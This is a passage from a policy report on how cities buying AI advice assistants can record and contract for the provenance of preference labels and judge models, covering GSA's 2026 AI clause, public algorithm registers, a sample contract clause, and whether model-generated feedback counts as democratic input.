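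Frazier and Reddie propose that buyers score a model's values directly, using a measure they call public reasoning fidelity. A committee for each field of government writes sealed scenarios and assembles the facts and competing arguments. A panel drawn by lot to mirror the people concerned studies this material and gives a decision with its reasons. The models get the same material, and the committee compares their decisions and reasons with the panel's. The closest model would receive a significant preference in purchasing. A model that reaches the panel's decision for reasons the panel rejects would score lower than one that matches both the decision and the reasons.

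For the benefits assistant, a panel that included past claimants might recommend appealing at once because a missed deadline is hard to undo and evidence can be added later. A model that recommended appealing because filing is free would get only partial credit.

Frazier and Reddie acknowledge the weaknesses. The measure rewards similarity to the public, so if the panel underestimates how often tribunals lower awards, a model that correctly warns about the risk loses points. Suppliers would train their models to score well. In technical fields, a lay panel may follow the committee's framing. And if officials absorb the reasoning of a model chosen because its reasoning resembles the majority's, policy proposals could become too uniform. On questions that divide the public, Frazier and Reddie would drop the single target and score whether a model represents each side fairly, which seems better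 for appeals.

In a purchase, losing bidders are usually entitled to an explanation of their scores, but explaining a score on a sealed scenario reveals the scenario, so it can't be reused. Comparing reasons also takes judgement, and a busy city might be tempted to have a commercial model do it, which would put a company's norms back into the score. Frazier and Reddie want a standing federal commission, with staggered terms and a cap on each party's seats, to run the process. A single city can't build that, but it could give a modest weight to a panel's ratings on the city's own contested questions. It could still ask for the label records, because a score for closeness doesn't show where a model's norms came from or when the supplier changes their source.

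### What the GSA clause reaches

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs many of the contracts through which federal agencies buy technology. During 2026 it rewrote its standard AI clause twice. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Alerts from two law firms describe the changes in the June draft: *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final version took effect on 19 October as a deviation from GSA's regulations, which let the agency use it before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports its main terms.

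| Term | March draft | June draft | From 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | "Ensure" compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" at factual, objective answers |
| Foreign AI | A ban that includes components | "Maximize the use of" US-controlled models, with room for incidental foreign components | Foreign-control terms, with relief for fully open models and open-source components |
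| Companies below the main contractor | Any service provider | Four roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Power to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Contractor's shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | A cap that officials set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

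The June draft came closest to covering preference labels. It would have barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through methods including "training data selection" and "fine-tuning". A supplier that chose a judge model for its politics would have breached it. The final clause drops most of this language. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the government can still request documents and testing methods tied to the principles. In the March draft, the documentation duty covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that never recorded which judge model it used would have had nothing to hand over. A label clause therefore has to require the supplier to create that record.

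The final clause's definition of a subcontractor also leaves out the makers of most judge models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the term covers firms that supply something in connection with the contract and process, transmit or handle government data. A company whose model scored training answers two years before the contract did neither. But if an agency pays a contractor to adapt a model, and the contractor sends the agency's prompts to a commercial judge through a paid service, the judge's maker handles government data. It then probably counts as a subcontractor and has to accept parts of the clause.

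Labels made during such a project probably belong to the government. The March draft gave the government ownership of the system's outputs, including annotations and synthetic data, and of any model fine-tuned for the government. A city should copy that term. It should also check the judge's terms of service, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. Wiley's lawyers note that the GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but an ordinary city contract with a reseller can't override the terms set by the judge's maker, so the city needs the maker's written permission.

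Public buyers can voluntarily adopt the EU's model contractual clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems, updated in 2025, requires the supplier to manage its training data properly, including its annotation and labelling. That gives a buyer firmer grounds than the GSA clause for asking how labelling was done. But the wording follows the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and treats labelling as a matter of data quality. It doesn't require the supplier to name the judge model, and it is unclear whether it covers labels that a separate company used to train the underlying model. A city could settle both points by adding one sentence.

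### A domestic model with a foreign judge

Suppose an American company trains a model in Virginia and uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to score the training answers, as the Swiss makers of Apertus did for their model. Federal rules on foreign control seem to barely cover this use of a foreign model.

The March draft was the most likely to cover a foreign judge model, since it banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". But a judge model only scores answers during training, so it affects the finished product's weights without being part of the product. A strict official might still object that a system trained with a Chinese judge was not wholly "developed and produced in the United States", as the draft required. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the line between American and foreign AI might be unworkable, and gave the example of an American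 company's model with training data labelled in Kenya. A foreign judge model raises the same difficulty even when no foreign workers are involved.

In the June draft, the strictest limits applied to the core model, data storage and the components that generate output, but not to a judge used only in training. The final clause does not relax the terms for open-weight models such as Qwen, whose makers publish the weights but not the training code and data. An agency that bought a Qwen model would therefore have to deal with the foreign-control terms. In this example, however, Alibaba supplies nothing under the contract and handles no government data.

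The company has no foreign training to report in answer to OMB's question about training outside the United States, because it ran Qwen on computers in Virginia. It would have to report hiring raters in Kenya, and perhaps running an American judge in an Irish data centre. But where the computers are doesn't affect what Alibaba's training taught the judge to prefer. A buyer who wants to know about that training has to ask the company who made the judge. The answer is a reason to test the judge, since its country of origin alone is a poor guide to how it scores advice about appeals.

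### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers object first that training methods are trade secrets. OMB's guidance partly supports them, advising agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable. The June draft went further and exempted source code, weights and trade secrets from disclosure. The objection is strong for weights and reasonable for a detailed rubric, which may have taken months to refine, but it is much weaker for the judge's name. The Japanese project named its judge and published its six scoring criteria and its rule for keeping pairs, although a public research institute has less to lose than a company. Some suppliers may also stay silent because naming the judge could reveal a breach of its maker's terms, which is not a reason a city needs to accommodate.

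The second objection is that supply chains are long. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer has no contract with the agency, may not know that the agency uses its model, and has no reason to sign anything. Will quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews on the rule the industry prefers, that "[o]bligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

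That is a sensible rule for protecting residents' data, and GSA largely adopted it. It is the wrong rule for values, because the buyer needs to know about a model's authorship. But a contract still can't compel answers from a company that hasn't signed it. The June draft would have let contractors rely on signed statements from companies further down the chain instead of binding those companies to the full terms. For labels, a city could ask the contractor to hand over what it has, request the rest from the model's maker, and list what it couldn't obtain. The city would then at least know which parts of the model's training it has to cover by testing.

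### The dispute over neutrality rules

Neutrality rules have a respectable purpose. A government that buys a model also buys the company's judgements about contested questions, and elected officials have a better claim than the company to decide what a public assistant should say. If the government never asks about values, it leaves them to the supplier. Even critics of the federal rules accept part of this argument. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

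The objection is that "ideological" can mean whatever the government of the day dislikes. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, which made the rule look partisan by its own standard. Later drafts removed the example, and the final clause dropped most of the neutrality language. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

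The remaining terms still give officials some leverage. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase McSherry said she couldn't define, and may suspend a model at any time. The drafts also let it keep its test questions secret. A supplier facing these terms might train its model to please whoever it thinks is writing the questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but sees less room for political misuse than in the earlier drafts.

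Both sides seem right about different rules. A published norm on a particular question, such as "the assistant must state both the appeal deadline and the risk of a lower award", is public control, and voters can object to it. A secret test for ideology gives officials the same power over the supplier but hides how they use it. A label provenance clause is less exposed to this problem because it requires disclosure and no particular viewpoint. Officials could still reject a bidder for using a judge model whose maker they dislike, which is a reason to publish the award criteria and stick to them.

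### Acceptance, changes and exit

Before paying in full, the city tests the assistant with the same system prompt, documents and filters it will have when residents use it. The city can adapt wording from the March draft, which let the government run its own benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users" and required the contractor to provide the tools. A city should add a pass mark that allows for chance variation in the scores.

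Suppose the city wants the assistant to state both the deadline and the risk in 95% of answers about appeals, and tests it on 100 separate questions. If the pass mark is 95, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 95% will fail by chance about 38% of the time. If the pass mark is 90, it will fail about 1% of the time, but an assistant with a true rate of 85% will pass about one time in ten. Using more questions reduces both errors. If the supplier trained the model for the city, the contract should also provide for measuring the judge's bias.

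The supplier will keep changing the model after acceptance. The GSA clause requires notice within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias in the output, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful. Letson and colleagues expect the June draft's version of this duty to require close monitoring, because updates often shift a model's behaviour subtly. These criteria are poorly suited to changes in values. If a new judge model leads the assistant to discourage appeals it used to encourage, the supplier may sincerely see no increase in bias or loss of truthfulness, and so report nothing.

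A better trigger is an event that the supplier can't overlook, such as a new model version, judge or rubric. The June draft used this kind of trigger for some changes, requiring 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced a model or a company in the supply chain. The March draft would also have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a successor alongside the existing model, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The city can use that time to repeat the acceptance test.

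Exit terms can destroy evidence the city has worked to obtain. The March draft required contractors to delete government data and any custom models when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. This protects residents' privacy, but it would erase the labels and the model version that the city needs to answer the woman who complained about her advice. The same draft gave agencies tools to export their data in open formats. The city should export the labels, rubric and test results first, and postpone deleting the model until the deadline for complaints and appeals has passed. If the supplier won't hand over its own model, it can agree to keep the old version running until then.

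### A sample clause

The following clause is an example that a lawyer would need to adapt to local law and the rest of the contract. It allows for the possibility that the supplier did not train the underlying model. It also lets the city publish the name of the judge model, for instance in an algorithm register.

> **Label provenance (illustration only).** (1) "Judge model" means a language model that scored, compared or criticised answers used to train the Model. "Label record" means the name, version and maker of each judge model and of each model that wrote training answers; the source of the prompts; the rubric or charter applied; the number of labels written by people and by models; and the rule for keeping or discarding answers. (2) The Supplier must give the Buyer a label record before acceptance. If another company trained the Model, the Supplier must provide all the information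 it holds, ask that company in writing for the rest, and list what remains unknown. (3) The Supplier may mark a rubric confidential but must let the Buyer's named officials read it. The Buyer may publish the name, version and maker of any judge model, and may show the full record to a court or regulator. (4) When adapting the Model for the Buyer, the Supplier must use only judge models and rubrics the Buyer has approved in writing. The Buyer owns the resulting labels. (5) The Supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the Model, a judge model or a rubric, and keep the previous version available for comparison during that time. If another company makes the change, the Supplier must give notice within seven days of learning of it. (6) Before deleting anything at the end of the contract, the Supplier must deliver the label record and the Buyer's labels in an open format. It must keep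 the last version of the Model in use available until the Buyer confirms that the period for complaints and appeals has ended. (7) If a label record is false or incomplete, other than for an unknown listed under (2), the Buyer may withhold payment. If the Supplier does not correct the record within 30 days of written notice, the Buyer may end the contract.

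## Recording the labels in an algorithm register

Once a contract lets the city publish the name of the judge model, the obvious place for it is an algorithm register, a public list in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Governments set these up mainly for residents. The woman who got cautious advice about her appeal could look up the assistant, see which model it runs on and find someone to ask. Other readers may find an entry more useful. A journalist can search for every office that uses the same model, and an auditor can compare the entry with the contract. In court, the entry is evidence of what officials knew and when. A neighbouring city can read it before buying the same thing. The Dutch register was meant for citizens but increasingly serves government bodies, supervisors and researchers, according to the responsible minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, *Brief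 van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

Britain, the Netherlands, the EU, the United States and Canada each have a register or are building one. None of these registers has a field for who or what labelled the training data.

### What each register asks for

British public bodies fill in a form described in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which covers tools used in decisions that affect the public. The form has a short first tier for general readers and a detailed second tier. An early field list, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, already included the outside supplier, its company number, its role and the terms on which it could access data. The current form also includes the name and version of each model and a description of the data used to develop it, so it requires the most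 detail about models of the five. An official could mention preference labels under development data, but nothing on the form prompts this.

The Dutch fields are looser. A consultation draft of the publication standard from MinBZK, the Dutch interior ministry, has headings for data, data sources, technical working, supplier and source code. These suit older kinds of government algorithm, such as a decision tree listed in the Algorithm Register that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. An official can explain a decision tree under "technical working" because somebody wrote its rules. For a language model, officials tend to fill the same field with a general description of how language models work.

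The EU database will list high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the company that provides a system enters its own name, the system's trade name and purpose, and a "basic and concise description" of the data it uses and its operating logic. The public body that uses the system adds a link to the company's entry and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Neither the company nor the public body has to name the underlying model. If the city's rights assessment found that the judge favoured caution, the summary could say so. That summary is probably the best place in the EU form for information about the labels.

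The American inventory lists federal agencies' uses of AI. Its 2024 template included questions about whether the agency had bought or built the system and what agency-owned data was used to train or test it. The data question did not cover a company's own training data, which would include the labels behind a purchased model. Canada's federal register lists each system's developer, vendor, capabilities and data sources.

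| Register | Training data | Base model | Supplier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard | Described | Name and version | Yes, with company number | No field |
| Dutch register | General "data" field | No separate field | Yes | No field |
| EU database | Brief description of data used | No field | Provider of the finished system | No field |
| US inventory | Agency-owned data only | No field | Yes, in the 2025 edition | No field |
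| Canadian register | General "data sources" field | No separate field | Yes | No field |

### Which duties bind, and from when

A city that runs an advice assistant probably doesn't have to list it in any of these registers. The British standard is mandatory for central departments and many of their agencies, but not for councils. The American and Canadian lists are federal. Dutch ministries have promised to register their high-risk systems, but the minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it was not the right time for a legal duty. The EU database is mandatory only for the AI Act's high-risk uses, which probably don't include an advice assistant.

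The dates for that duty became confusing in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, but the general start date stayed at 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot |
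| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for listed high-risk uses such as benefits, including the Article 27 rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use when the rules began |

*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. The amended text seems narrower, because the date appears in a paragraph about systems that were on the market or in use before the rules applied. A city that launches a new system in 2028 should therefore expect to comply immediately. An older system loses its grace period if its design changes significantly. Retraining a model with labels from a different judge might count as such a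 change, though the amendment doesn't cover this case.

The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not the fifth section, which contains the duty to register. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore treats the duty as formally applicable since August 2026. A lawyer could argue that there is nothing to register yet, because the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Henning's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission doesn't expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. Either way, a city with a high-risk system can't file an entry until the database opens, but it can draft one and publish it on its own website.

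### How complete the registers are

The Dutch register is the easiest to measure because it publishes its own statistics. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, but at least a third of the country's 342 municipalities had published none. Some, such as Gouda, had not joined, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing. A very small municipality may have little to register, but this is unlikely for a city of 120,000 people.

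Registers elsewhere are more uneven. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would become mandatory. The American inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, but an earlier edition had proved unreliable. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 out of 20 agencies. Canada opened its register in November 2025 with about 400 systems. These totals can't be compared directly, since one country may count a spelling checker that another leaves out.

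### An entry for a service built on Apertus

Suppose a Dutch city builds its benefits assistant on Apertus 1.5, the open Swiss model, and runs it on its own computers. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the city uses the smaller one. Under the main Dutch headings, an official might write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and impact | Answers residents' questions about benefits, including how to appeal. Makes no decisions. |
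| Human intervention | Staff read a sample of conversations every month. |
| Data | The city's web pages and official guidance on benefits. |
| Technical working | The open language model Apertus 1.5 writes an answer based on passages from these documents. |
| Supplier | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. |
| Source code | Link to the public Apertus repositories. |
| Impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment, September 2026. |

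This entry is accurate, but readers would wrongly conclude that no company's norms are involved, because the supplier field names three public institutions. Xu and colleagues document that the smaller model wrote twelve answers to each of 242,688 prompts, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness, producing about 2.9 million scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair. In a final, much shorter stage, the same Qwen model read answers to safety questions alongside the project's charter and wrote feedback on how to follow the charter more closely.

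The developers also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers in that last stage. It then followed the charter better than it did with Qwen's feedback, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but self-criticism lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so they chose Qwen. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but a city that wants a model to give advice on benefits might have chosen differently, and it can't know there was a choice unless someone records it.

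Even the model's name is too vague to identify the labels. The 70-billion-parameter version first learned from 245,898 pairs scored by a different and much larger Qwen model, which rated truthfulness, honesty and instruction following as well as helpfulness. Its makers then dropped the charter stage because mathematics scores fell, and traced the fall to a configuration error only after the release. If the city switched to the 70-billion-parameter version, "Apertus 1.5" would still be correct, although the labels behind the assistant had changed considerably.

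This could mislead a careful auditor too. The project has published its preference pairs, which few developers do, but those pairs were made for the larger model. Someone who downloaded them to study the city's assistant would be reading labels that were not used to train it.

Four more fields in the register would fix most of this. In the example below, the training details come from Xu and colleagues, and the city's check is invented.

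| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge model and version | Qwen3.6-27B, made by Alibaba. Scored the training answers and wrote feedback on some of them. |
| Rubric | Scores: helpfulness only. Feedback: the Apertus charter. Links to both texts. |
| Share of human labels | None of the 242,688 preference pairs. The city has added no labels. |
| Last check against people | 3 November 2026, on 400 pairs of answers about appeals. The judge chose the encouraging answer in 62% of pairs, a panel of residents in 51%. |

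The last field includes a result as well as a date, because a date alone would show only that somebody had run a test. An overall share of human labels could be misleading. If the city later trained the assistant on 2,000 labels from residents, the overall human share would be only 0.8%. But those labels would all concern benefits and would come last in training, so readers could underestimate their effect on advice about appeals. Giving the share for each round of training avoids this problem.

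The first tier, which residents read, needs only two sentences: "An Alibaba model, rather than people, scored the answers this assistant learned from. In our test, the model was more likely than residents to prefer answers that encouraged people to appeal."

### How entries go wrong

The Algoritmeregister team interviewed users of the Dutch register and watched them click through it. Most found it clear, easy to use and reliable, and the most common request was for fewer empty and badly completed fields. If the form had twenty questions about labels, most would be left blank, which is a reason to stop at four and to accept "the supplier doesn't know" as an answer. Language is also an obstacle. The register's English descriptions are machine translations with a warning about errors, and there is no Turkish version for a claimant who speaks Turkish at home.

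Entries also go out of date without anyone noticing. British records have carried a completion date since at least the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), and Dutch records show when they were last edited. Neither date shows whether the supplier has since replaced the model behind a paid service. The 30-day notice in the sample contract clause could also trigger an update to the register.

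Several companies usually contribute to a system that a public body buys, but a register's supplier field tends to name only the seller. An entry for Palo Alto's assistant would name Citibot. It might not name the maker of the language model, and would be even less likely to name the maker of the judge model that supplied the preference labels.

EU law puts entries for police, migration and border systems in a closed part of the EU database. Article 49, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), leaves the description of data and operating logic out of even that part, so officials who can see the closed entries won't find an obvious place for label information there either. Any good reasons for hiding how a border system picks people out apply much less to the name of the model that labelled its training data.

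A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The EU's legislators rejected the Commission's plan to stop requiring registration for such systems, but they deleted the field in which the provider summarised its reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists can no longer read even the summary.

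### Whether registers change anything

Critics call registers a box-ticking exercise, and the Dutch ministries' plans partly support them. The economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer that each of its organisations would publish all its high-risk systems and at least one "impactful" algorithm, if it had any, by the end of 2025. A memo from the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid (2025), the health ministry, set the same minimum of one for that year and left the rest until 2026. An organisation with ten impactful algorithms could meet that minimum by publishing only the least controversial one.

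Registration can also help, because an office has to know that it uses a language model before it can check a judge model's leanings. According to the same memo, parts of the health ministry had not yet worked out which impactful algorithms they were using, and the commitment to register gave them a deadline for finding out.

At least one entry has clearly led to outside scrutiny. In January 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security's inventory named NEC as the company behind Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces. Wired reported it the same week. The app was already controversial, but the public had not known who supplied it. NEC also made the software in the *Bridges* case, so a lawyer could now connect the app to a published judgment about another of the company's products. The disclosure didn't stop anyone from using the app, and one case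 is little evidence of how often entries lead to scrutiny. But it suggests that a name is more useful than a paragraph of description, because people can search for a name. If so, the judge model's name would be the most valuable of the four added fields.

Visible gaps in a register can also be useful. The British committee could embarrass the government with the number 33 only because the records were public, and anyone in Maastricht can see that their city has published nothing. But such gaps help only if readers have some way to press for an answer. Instead of a legal duty, the Dutch minister proposes that an independent auditor would check an organisation against a common framework, and the organisation's leaders would answer to the elected council for the result. He has also asked the government's own auditors to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries.

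That plan seems sound for cities that already publish, though it does less about those that don't join. A legal duty would reach them but could produce more badly completed fields. The plan and the duty would work better together, especially for labels, because a city can easily copy an entry about a judge model from a supplier's brochure, and residents would struggle to verify it. An auditor can compare the entry with the label record the supplier had to hand over under the contract, and a councillor can ask why the model hasn't been checked against people's judgments for two years.

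## Deciding whether synthetic feedback counts as democratic or administrative input

If the councillor asks why nobody has checked the assistant against people's judgments, an official might answer that the labels already reflect what residents want. The official could mean that the judge model predicts what residents would say, or that it applies norms they have approved. The official might also think the judge's verdicts deserve weight in their own right.

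Calling synthetic feedback democratic input requires different evidence from calling it administrative input, and gives the labels different standing. Democratic input carries weight because it comes from people entitled to a say in the decision. Administrative input is evidence or advice that an official weighs and takes responsibility for. A vote by claimants would be democratic input, while an actuary's report, however good, is administrative input.

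### Three claims about a judge's labels

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human raters can play. Under "extension", raters apply the developers' views to cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers can overrule any label they dislike. Under "evidence", developers use labels to learn about something independent of their own views, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under "authority", developers have a reason to act on a label because of who gave it, whether or not it is correct.

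If a city says its labels predict residents' views, it is treating the labels as evidence of what residents prefer. It should then record how much residents would disagree with each other, as well as which side would win. If the city says instead that its labels apply an approved charter, it is claiming that they extend residents' judgment rather than the developers'. Residents, or someone answerable to them, must then be able to overrule the model that produces the labels.

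It is much harder to claim that synthetic feedback has authority. Coyne doubts that even an individual human rater has it, and suggests that raters acquire it only as a randomly chosen or representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature". Even then, the developers would probably have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions. A judge model is not a member of the public, and nobody chose it to represent anyone.

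If a model came to judge advice about appeals better than residents do, its labels would be better evidence about matters of fact, such as how often tribunals lower an award. They still wouldn't settle how much risk a claimant should take, because there is no agreed standard for calling the model's judgment better on that question. The city council could vote to follow the model's judgments, within the legal limits on delegation, but the authority would then be the council's.

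Confusing these roles risks what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", in which developers present labels as independent evidence or as the public's choice while keeping control themselves. A city would be doing this if it said "residents taught the assistant" when a commercial model produced the labels, even if the model had predicted residents' views correctly.

### How well models predict what people would say

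Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. They then compared the models with small polls. A model is "worth" r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of r random people:

r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options. V is the average variance of one person's answer. For a single question, V is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options, where θ is the true share of people choosing each option. If opinion splits 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

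On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were about as accurate as a random sample of 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, they were about as accurate as a sample of 7 to 49. On questions that split 60 to 40, a model as accurate as 23 respondents would typically miss by about ten percentage points, so its estimate wouldn't reliably distinguish that split from an even one.

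The averages also hide large errors. On the older surveys, half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. It did worse on populations underrepresented online, and was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wider set of countries. Nobody seems to have tested the models on Turkish-speaking benefit claimants in one city, who may well be among the harder cases.

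Asking more models hardly helps. Counted separately, the sixteen models were worth 207 respondents on the older surveys, but combined they were worth only 25, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between judges from different companies is therefore a poor check here too.

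Adding real survey answers improved the estimates far more. For twenty American groups, defined by characteristics such as age, ideology and party, the best model's estimates alone were as informative as answers from 27 members of the group. When Bang and colleagues gave the model the actual result for the whole population, that number rose to 163. A city that has already polled its residents might therefore use a model to estimate how groups differ, though it would still need to check the estimates for groups unlike those in the study.

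Other work gives reasons for that check. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a simulator whose agreement score was 0.85 for all respondents but 0.40 for conservatives. With only 215 conservatives, the margin of error around their score ran from 0 to 0.65, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that accurate averages don't guarantee accurate differences between groups.

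A different problem appears when a model plays individual people instead of estimating percentages. Simulated samples vary too little and tend to flatten or caricature groups, according to the studies that *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises. One reason, according to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), is that people with the same demographic profile look identical to the model. Two claimants of the same age and income may disagree about appeals because one won her last appeal and the other lost money.

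An ordinary preference label is a worse forecast than any of these because it records only which draft won. Treated as a prediction, it implies that everyone prefers that draft. On questions where residents split 60 to 40, a judge that always picked the majority's draft would have a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, making it worth 0.48/0.32, or 1.5 respondents. Guessing an even split every time would be worth 24 respondents. If a city wants a forecast, it should ask the judge what share of residents would prefer each draft and record that share.

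### Whether a perfect forecast would be a vote

The most accurate way to combine a poll with a model's forecast is to count the model as some number of extra respondents. Suppose 27 of 50 residents (54%) prefer the encouraging draft, and a model worth 23 respondents predicts 70%. The combined estimate is (27 + 23 × 0.70)/73, or about 59%, which is probably closer than 54% to what residents think. In a ballot, the same calculation would be fraud because it would add about 16 votes for the encouraging draft and 7 for the cautious one that nobody cast.

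Synthetic feedback would still differ from democratic input even if it forecast residents' views perfectly. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) lists six things that democratic procedures provide: equal standing, control over those who exercise power, a chance to take part in public life, reasons for losers to accept defeat, opportunities to change one's mind through contact with opponents, and better decisions. A perfect forecast might lead to better decisions, but it gives residents no control over officials, who choose whether to commission it and whether to follow it.

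It also gives the losers little reason to accept the result. They can watch a vote count and demand a recount, but they can't inspect how a language model reached its figure. Lazar and Manuali argue that procedures for reconciling competing interests have to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models may never meet those criteria. People could also only know that the forecasts were perfect by comparing them with real votes, so a city that stopped asking residents would gradually lose its grounds for trusting the model.

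The best reply is to compare the forecast with what usually happens. Cities don't hold referendums on how their chatbots discuss appeals, and consultations mostly attract organised groups and people with spare time. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes this argument for simulating lay judgment where the realistic alternative is either no consultation or one that commercial or political interests can capture. It concedes that the method becomes less reliable for narrower groups.

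That is a good argument for using forecasts as evidence. If an accurate forecast showed that most claimants wanted a clear warning about risk, officials who ignored it would owe them an explanation. But the forecast, like an accurate opinion poll, would not be a decision by the people it describes.

The stakes matter too. Lazar and Manuali say equality and control matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the state's coercive power. They even hope language models will give people complex personal advice they can't find by searching government websites. They would probably welcome a reliable benefits assistant but object if the same judge's scores decided whose late appeal the city heard.

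According to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), some companies already sell "synthetic audiences" that predict reactions to a proposal, but nobody has shown that these reproduce the breadth of real people's preferences. A simulated audience can still suggest questions the public might ask, for example about cost. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used data from South Korea's public deliberation on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, concludes that its results are evidence against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

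*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) sensibly suggests that researchers survey more people on questions where a model predicts their answers poorly. For example, a model may predict well who would pay more for an oat-milk latte but poorly who would support a ban on gas stoves. An office could likewise reserve its panel's time for pairs like the appeal drafts.

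### Applying a charter that people approved

An official who decides whether illness excuses a late appeal applies a rule that a legislature passed, and nobody expects a vote on each case. A judge model that applies a charter approved by residents may be in the same position, depending on who chose the charter, how much it leaves undecided, and who can correct the model's interpretation.

Researchers chose the principles in Anthropic's first constitution. The company later tried Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed some wording and trained a research model on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the clauses for a deployed model. In Coyne's terms, a judge applying that constitution extends the group's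 judgments instead of the company's.

Even then, the charter may do little to determine which draft the judge picks. Suppose residents approve the principle "Help people use their rights and protect them from avoidable risk." The encouraging draft serves the first half, while the cautious draft serves the second. The judge chooses between them based on how it was trained to interpret those words, and the residents never approved that choice.

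A city can find such gaps by showing contested pairs of drafts to the people who approved the charter and asking which draft fits it better. If they split evenly, the charter doesn't settle the question, whichever draft the judge picks. If most of them choose one draft and the judge picks the other, the judge is misapplying the charter.

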